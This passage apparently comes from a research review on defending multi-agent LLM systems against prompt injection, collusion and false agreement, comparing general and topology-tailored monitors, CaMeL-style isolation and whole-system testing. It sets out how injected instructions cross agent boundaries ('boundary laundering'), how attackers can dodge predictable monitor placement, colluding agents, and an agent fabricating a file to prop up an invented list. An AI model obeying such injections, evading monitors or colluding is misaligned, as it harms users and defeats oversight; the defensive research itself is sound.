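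The topology was a star throughout, so this failure can't be the result of moving a defence to a new topology. A monitor tailored to stars would also miss the flaw if it still checked one action at a time. The result doesn't establish a cost of generality either, because that would require comparison with a tool that performed better. The best of the other defences, the dual-LLM design, had a success rate only six points lower than the monitor's, well within the noise. The result does support a weaker form of Premise 3. The danger might be detectable in the combined code even though it isn't in single actions, and software can inspect combined code in any topology.

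At the setting that produced the 12% figure, the monitor also blocked at least one harmless action in 28% of ordinary tasks, although the agents usually found another way to finish. Raising the threshold cut false alarms from 27 to 3 but let 30% of the compromised agents' attacks succeed. A fair comparison of guards therefore needs equal false-alarm rates.

ORBIT contains less evidence about topology than its list of features suggests. Without a defence, a single Qwen3 agent completed 17% of the harmful browser tasks, a star 36% and a mesh 22%. Each of the four defences cut the star's rate to between 7% and 10%, below that of the undefended single agent, though part of this drop may have occurred because different language models judged the undefended and defended runs. The researchers did not test the defences on the single agent or the mesh, so these figures don't show whether the defences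 work better on stars than elsewhere.

The only defended runs on other topologies involved agents that assign software jobs to developers, with three-quarters of them colluding to favour themselves. On a star, a mesh and a flat network, the colluders gained no measurable advantage even without a defence. The defences therefore had nothing to prevent, and the runs can't be used to judge whether defences carry over. Hagag and colleagues draw no empirical conclusion from them.

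### Topology, threat and data as causes of failure

Comparing the transfer tests suggests which changes an operator should worry about most. Raw losses in AUROC can mislead, because a detector that starts at 0.95 can lose more than one that starts at 0.70 before it is no better than guessing. The last column therefore divides each loss by how far above guessing a detector trained for the new conditions scored.

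| Change between training and use | Detector | Loss in AUROC | Share of the margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regular topology to another | FGLGuard | 0 to 0.03 | 0% to 7% |
| Random graphs to a regular topology | FGLGuard | 0.03 to 0.06 | 7% to 16% |
| A regular topology to sparse random graphs | FGLGuard | 0.11 to 0.15 | 53% to 71% |
| Prompt injection to memory attacks | G-Safeguard | 0.32 to 0.35 | 70% to 79% |
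| Synthetic tool attacks to five other data sets | G-Safeguard | 0.07 to 0.64 | 40% to over 100% |

The rows come from different tasks and models, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Changing the threat or the data usually removed most of a detector's value. Changing the topology did so in only one direction, when a detector trained on a regular network was tested on sparse random graphs. By this measure, that loss was nearly as large as the loss from a new kind of attack, so topology can't be dismissed as a cause of failure. But the failure was confined to narrowly trained tools. The detector with the broadest training kept at least 84% of its margin on every regular topology.

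Yu, Jiang and colleagues argue that the remaining difficulty comes from message content rather than the shape of the graph, since detectors transferred easily among the three regular topologies. This distinction matters less to an operator than to a researcher, because an operator who redesigns the network changes both which agents read each other's messages and what they write.

### A general framework with rules for each agent

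The broadest test of a general tool is *MAS-Guard*, which researchers at Oracle published in October 2026. It has three kinds of protection:

- Detectors inside each agent look for injected instructions and for risky tool calls that the user didn't ask for.
- Fixed checks enforce a list of permitted routes between agents, message formats and capabilities.
- A language model compares each message with a written "charter" that describes the agent's role and the topics it may or may not handle.

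The detectors, the fixed checks and the charter can each let an action through, send it back to the agent with feedback, ask the user for confirmation or block it. If they disagree, the strictest decision applies. In one test, a request for a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The detectors and the fixed checks allowed it, but the charter did not.

The researchers tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with three models. Attack success fell from 27.1% to 4.8% with GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 30.9% to 8.8% with Grok 4.3. The agents' scores on legitimate tasks fell by at most 1.6 points. MAS-Guard had the lowest overall attack success of nine defences with every model.

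More than half of the attacks in those averages targeted single agents. Recalculating the GPT-5.6 Terra results separately, with each benchmark weighted by its number of attacks, changes what appears to have protected the multi-agent systems.

| Protection in use | Four multi-agent benchmarks | Two single-agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Detectors only | 10.8% | 5.3% |
| Routes, formats and capabilities only | 13.3% | 37.4% |
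| Charters only | 5.5% | 35.3% |
| All three | 5.0% | 4.7% |

The detectors, which are the most general part, stopped most attacks on single agents but few on groups. On ACIArena, a benchmark in which injected instructions spread between agents, they reduced attack success only from 24.0% to 23.8%. The charters cut it to 12.0% with the help of information about each agent's job, which is part of the architecture but not of the topology.

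The list of permitted routes is the part of MAS-Guard most closely tied to topology, and the fixed checks that include it had almost no effect. A likely reason is that the attacks travelled along routes the list had to permit because the agents needed them for their work.

The same MAS-Guard software can therefore be used across applications, but someone has to write the charters and routes for each one. For these tests, a coding assistant running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them from each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases. If that works as well outside benchmarks, tailoring a general tool to a new system could take little effort. MAS-Guard also has to be able to intercept the messages between agents, and it can't inspect what happens inside an agent that another company runs.

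The tests varied the topology, but the reported results don't show its effect. ACIArena alone covers 34 configurations, including debates, software teams and groups that vote. The paper reports only an average attack success rate across them, which is 11.0% with the full MAS-Guard. If each configuration had the same number of attacks, that average could come from success rates of about 10% to 12% in every configuration, or from 100% in three and about 2% in the other 31. Breaking down the existing results by configuration would show how much the rate varies, without new runs.

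FIDES, one of the rival defences, provides further evidence for general tools. It keeps untrusted text out of the context of the model that plans the agent's actions, and it doesn't use the communication graph. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it cut attack success on ACIArena to 1.2% and on AgentLeak, a benchmark of private information leaking between agents, from 23.1% to zero. Its average attack success rate across the four multi-agent benchmarks was 1.4%, lower than MAS-Guard's 5.0%, and its scores on legitimate tasks there stayed within the researchers' limit. It lost the overall comparison mainly because agents using it answered only 49% of ordinary questions correctly on a single-agent benchmark, down from 81%. It also gave no protection on TAMAS, whose attacks include collusion and impersonation as well as injection, so it too was limited more by the kind of attack than by the architecture.

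An attack success rate of 1.2% across so many configurations leaves a topology-aware tool little room to do better against that attack, though MAS-Guard's 11.0% leaves more. None of the nine defences was a graph-based detector such as G-Safeguard, so it is unknown whether one would have stopped the attacks that got through.

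## Ways to keep a general tool and cover particular structures

Instead of building a separate tool for every design, an operator can keep one general tool and add tests that suit the structure, change the connections between agents when an attack begins, limit what untrusted text can cause the system to do, or test each finished system as a whole.

### Adding tests to suit the structure

Of these options, the one that takes the least work is to keep one library of tests and add a few for each system, as TrinityGuard's add-on modules allow. Hubs, votes and shared records each bring known hazards, so the developer can add the matching test for each of these features that the system has.

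For the four-agent research team, the choice might look like this:

| Concern | Star, with the coordinator at the hub | Debate, with all four agents voting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Send whole requests to the coordinator under its real prompt and count refusals | Send them to all four agents and check whether a refusal stops the job |
| Injected instruction | Plant one in a web page and see whether the coordinator passes it to the coder as a task | Plant one in a web page and see whether the coder obeys it, at once or after others repeat it |
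| False claim | Falsify the coordinator's first message | Have one agent defend a false rainfall figure in every round |
| User's limits | Check that "delete nothing" survives the coordinator's restatement | Low priority, since every agent reads the user's own words |
| False agreement | Low priority, since one agent decides | Compare the vote with one in which agents reconsider alone |
| Monitor positions | The channel from coordinator to coder, and the coder's actions | The three channels into the coder, its actions, and every agent's first answer |

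In the star, an instruction in a web page can reach the coder only through the coordinator. In the debate, it can take five routes that visit no agent twice: the direct channel, two routes through one other agent, and two through both other agents. A guard at the coder's inputs covers all five, but it must monitor three channels instead of one. Both systems can use the same planted instructions, judge and log format.

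This approach covers only hazards that someone has already linked to a feature, so a new kind of structure gets no extra tests until someone discovers how it fails.

### Choosing monitor positions by experiment

The graph alone is a poor guide to where monitors should go. To test this, *MESA* corrupted the messages on one channel at a time and recorded how often a correct outcome became wrong. In a customer-service system whose agents each held different facts, the most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

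MESA tries to find those channels without any attack data. It combines six measures of the graph with two experiments on ordinary tasks. One deletes a channel, and the other keeps the channel but replaces its messages with empty filler. If accuracy drops, the system depends on that channel. With enough budget to monitor a tenth of the channels, four ways of choosing them covered these shares of the successful attacks:

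| Method of choosing channels | Successful attacks covered |
|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% |
| Graph measures only | 16.9% |
| Graph measures and experiments | 33.9% |
| Known attack results (the best possible) | 39.6% |

Random choice covers more than 10% because a small network has to round up to a whole channel.

The researchers then added a detector that checks whether a message agrees with the receiver's other evidence. On the top fifth of channels, it prevented 32.2% of attacks, and accuracy on ordinary tasks was 93.3%. On the same number of randomly chosen channels, it prevented 14.0% of attacks, with 97.4% accuracy. On every channel, it prevented 34.0%, with 90.9% accuracy. Informed placement therefore stopped more than twice as many attacks as random placement, but it also spoiled more ordinary work. Compared with monitoring every channel, it stopped slightly fewer attacks and needed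 four-fifths fewer inspections. This supports Premise 4 for an operator that can inspect only a small share of messages, but not for one that can inspect them all.

Informed placement is also predictable. In sparse networks with two protected channels, attackers who knew which two were protected and corrupted three others succeeded 58% of the time. Choosing the two protected channels at random from the top four in the ranking cut this to 48%. The ranking helps less in debates, where every agent sees the question and can check a corrupted message against it.

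### Changing the connections during a run

A monitor can also trigger a change in the network of agents. *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network to track the agents' exchanges over time and calculate two measures of risk, node risk entropy for each agent and edge attack conductivity for each channel. The software uses these measures to find weak points, then removes high-risk channels and isolates groups of compromised agents.

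With GPT-4o, TopoSHIELD reduced toxicity by 58% and kept the success rate above 90%. If that rate refers to ordinary tasks, TopoSHIELD lowered it by less than ten percentage points, even if it had been 100% before. But 42% of the toxicity remained, and an injected instruction can succeed if a single message gets through. Toxicity also doesn't measure whether an agent carried out a harmful action.

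The damage from a false alarm depends on the topology. In a four-agent star, removing any channel isolates an agent, and isolating the coordinator stops the whole job. A complete graph of four agents stays connected after losing any two of its six channels. Miao and colleagues saw a false alarm of this kind when BlindGuard flagged a harmless agent at the centre of a star and cut its outgoing channels. An attacker who could make a hub look suspicious might use the defence to shut the system down.

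Rewiring therefore suits dense networks better than stars, although even in dense networks it can remove honest agents that would have corrected the others. In a star, an operator could let the software isolate outer agents automatically but have it hold the hub's messages for a person to check.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Monitoring and rewiring both depend on detecting an attack. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start instead from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both agents and detectors rely on current language models. Their six patterns get stronger guarantees by restricting what the agent can do.

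| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Reacting to what an action finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Adding a step later |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Detail that doesn't fit the narrow answer |
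| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Planning based on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, and the program handles the outside text | Steps that the program didn't anticipate |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Details of the request that the reply might need |

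Some of these patterns still let an attacker change the content of an action. If an agent plans to read a calendar and email the day's schedule to the user's boss, an instruction hidden in the calendar can't add a second email, but it can change what the first one says. In the research team, the web reader could be limited to returning years and rainfall totals, so that it couldn't pass on an instruction to send files, but it could still pass on a false total.

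CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) uses the code-then-execute pattern. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a Python program. To process outside text, the program calls a second model that has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from, so it can also enforce rules such as never emailing private data to a stranger.

### Secure agents in an insecure team

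Giving every agent this protection doesn't secure the team. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents. A user asked the coordinator to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The applicant database contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address.

1. The database agent fetched the text as a stored value, which its planning model never read.
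2. The coordinator had it summarised, again without showing it to its own planning model, and put the summary into a message to the notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated this message as a request from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to its program.

Each agent followed its own rules, but the text changed from data to instruction when it crossed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any tree of two or more agents that includes a tool that returns untrusted text, as long as users can make requests that pass one tool's results to another. The hazard meets the test for Premise 1 because it disappears if a single CaMeL agent holds all the tools.

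The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message to a subordinate agent into an instruction and a set of sealed values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each value is sent with the record of its origin. Across five models, with 949 attack runs each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

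The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all through boundary laundering. The attack goals came from a benchmark for single agents, so an attacker who aimed at the boundary would probably succeed more often.

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Without CaMeL, those two models had let through only 0% and 1.5% of the benchmark attacks, respectively, so an operator using them would lose about 14 points of task success for little measured gain in security. The reason to accept that loss is to protect against stronger attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their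 methods succeeded against every frontier model.

The principle that text should not gain authority when it passes from one agent to another applies to any topology, but multi-CaMeL so far works only on trees. The research team could use it when its agents are arranged as a star, which is a kind of tree, but not when they are arranged as a debate. In a debate, the agents don't each have a single parent, and they need to read one another's answers, which multi-CaMeL would hide from their planning models.

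*SPA* (2026) extends these guarantees by carrying labels for secrecy and trustworthiness from one user request to the next, so that text saved during one request can't become an instruction in a later one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES, the defence that did well against injection in the MAS-Guard tests, has a proof that covers only one fixed agent loop. CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence, such as when untrusted text determines which branch of a program runs, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

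None of these protections addresses false agreement or collusion. Debaters can copy a peer's wrong answer, and sellers can match one another's prices using public data, without breaking any rule about where instructions come from. An operator still needs separate checks for those hazards.

### Testing the deployed system as a whole

Testing the complete system can catch failures that no restriction on text would prevent, but nobody can test every possible system. A laboratory that wanted to compare six topologies, 20 threats, five defence settings and five models would have 3,000 combinations to test.

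| Factors included | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 6 topologies × 20 threats | 120 |
| × 5 defence settings | 600 |
| × 5 models, with all agents running the same one | 3,000 |
| × 625 ways to give four agents their own models, instead of 5 | 375,000 |

At 50 runs per combination, the third row needs 150,000 runs and the fourth needs 18.75 million. The MESA experiments used about 240,000 runs and 8,100 hours of processor time on A100 chips. At that rate, the fourth row would take one chip 72 years. Six topologies are also a small selection, because ten agents have 45 possible two-way channels, which allow more than 35 trillion different graphs.

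Software testers often handle this problem by choosing combinations so that every pair of settings, such as a star with prompt injection or a debate with a particular model, appears at least once. For the table's 3,000 combinations, testing 120 is enough, which takes 6,000 runs.

Pairwise testing can miss a hazard that needs three conditions at once. In the *MasDrift* experiments, agents broke the user's limits most often in a hierarchy with a strong coordinator and weak workers. A pairwise plan could include that mix of models only in a network of peers, where agents rarely broke those limits. Covering every set of three settings in the example takes 600 combinations and 30,000 runs.

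An operator has a much smaller job than a laboratory, because it needs to test only the system it will use. With one topology and one choice of models, testing 20 threats with and without the chosen defence makes 40 combinations, or 2,000 runs at 50 runs each. The operator could begin with ten runs of each combination, which would give it an 89% chance of seeing a failure that occurs one time in five. It could then spend the remaining runs on combinations that showed some harm or would have severe consequences. It could also drop threats that have no path through the system, such as web injection in a team that reads no outside text.

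Results from whole-system tests apply only to the version tested. A system that passes all 50 runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%. The tests also reveal failures without identifying which feature caused them. In a market, no operator can assemble the whole system to test it, because other firms own the other agents.

### Changing networks, stale tools and false patterns

One argument against tailored tools is that some systems change their connections during a run. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* describes how an attacker could manipulate the agent that designs the network into connecting a public chatbot to a sensitive database. A check of the design before deployment would miss this connection because it wouldn't exist yet.

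One answer to this objection is to apply the tool's rules to paths instead of to a fixed graph. A rule might forbid any route from an agent that reads web pages to one that can send files, unless the route passes through a guard. Software can check each new graph against the rule before delivering any messages. The operator could also limit the designing agent to a list of structures that have passed whole-system tests, though this would sacrifice some flexibility.

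Some methods in this section cannot adapt when the network changes. MESA needs channels that last long enough for it to measure them. Multi-CaMeL could in principle protect Claude Code's subagents, which form a tree, but not its teams.

Both general and tailored tools become outdated. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes two causes that can weaken a general detector: attackers adapt to the defence, and the normal behaviour of agents drifts as the system grows. A tailored tool can also become outdated when the network changes. How much that matters depends on how much work it takes to update the tool. A list of tests chosen by feature only requires rechecking the configuration, and a MESA ranking requires new runs of ordinary tasks. A detector trained for one topology may need new labelled attacks, which is hard to justify given the small gains that specialised detectors showed in the transfer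 tests.

The risk of false patterns is more serious. Suppose five topologies each have a true attack success rate of 20%, and an experimenter runs 50 attacks on each. The gap between the best and worst results would average about 13 percentage points by chance alone. An experimenter who then built a guard for the "worst" topology would be protecting one that is no more dangerous than the others. With 500 attacks on each, the average gap would shrink to about 4 points.

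Even a real pattern may hold for only one model. Hagag and colleagues found that the star was by far the most dangerous topology for Qwen3-VL, which completed 37% of harmful browser tasks in the star and 20% to 21% in the chain and mesh. Llama 70B completed the most in the mesh, at 36%, but that was only one task in 100 more than in another topology.

MESA gives an example of how tailoring to attack data can fail. On topologies left out of the training, weights learned for each measure from past attacks scored 0.630, which was worse than the 0.650 from weighting all the measures equally. A developer can reduce the risk of false patterns by adding a test only when there is a plausible mechanism behind it, and by confirming any difference between topologies with new runs on a second model.

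### What official guidance asks for

The Australian government's August 2026 report, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, sorts systems into three tiers by who governs the agents. In the first tier, one organisation controls all the agents. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules. In the third, agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. The Gradient Institute, which wrote the report, offers controls for each tier and leaves operators to choose among them.

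The government's summary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* states that the available controls depend entirely on how much governance the agents share, "not on the agents' architecture, task, or scale". The full report is less absolute, since it treats delegation and group discussion as separate sources of risk, though it doesn't provide separate checklists for star and debate structures.

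- Where agents delegate, its suggested controls include narrower permissions at each handover, a new authorisation check before each privileged action, and a shutdown command that reaches every subagent.
- Where agents discuss and vote, they include using different models, hiding the first answers, varying the order of contributions and adding a dissenting agent.

Both positions can be right, because a system's features determine which controls are relevant, while its governance determines who can apply them. A company that runs a debate among its own agents can store each agent's first answer, but it can't demand the same from a competitor's agents in a market.

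Some of the suggested controls are weak on their own. The report cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. It also describes a mid-2025 case in which an OpenAI model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name, and four agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for it. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the error, and a monitor that read only messages could have missed the file that kept it going.

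The Gradient Institute's interviews with companies suggest that tests tailored to stars and trees would be the most useful at present, because they would cover most of the systems described. As of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately built networks of connected agents, and the main exception was coding tools in which a lead agent directs workers.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the organisation's list of agent threats to multi-agent systems. It uses MAESTRO, a Cloud Security Alliance framework that divides a system into layers. According to MAESTRO's *Overview*, part of a playbook based on the guide, an analyst looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that arise between layers. The analysis includes the channels between agents, but it divides a system mainly by software layer rather than by how the agents are connected. The guide's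 three worked examples, summarised in MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, also differ mainly by application: expense processing, autonomous agents built with ElizaOS, and agents that use MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools.

A star-shaped system and a debate built from the same components could start with much the same list of threats, and the analyst would have to notice that only the debate has a vote that an attacker could corrupt. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, identify several gaps more closely tied to particular structures, including reasoning failures along chains of planners and executors, unsafe escalation through delegation, and covert coordination between agents.
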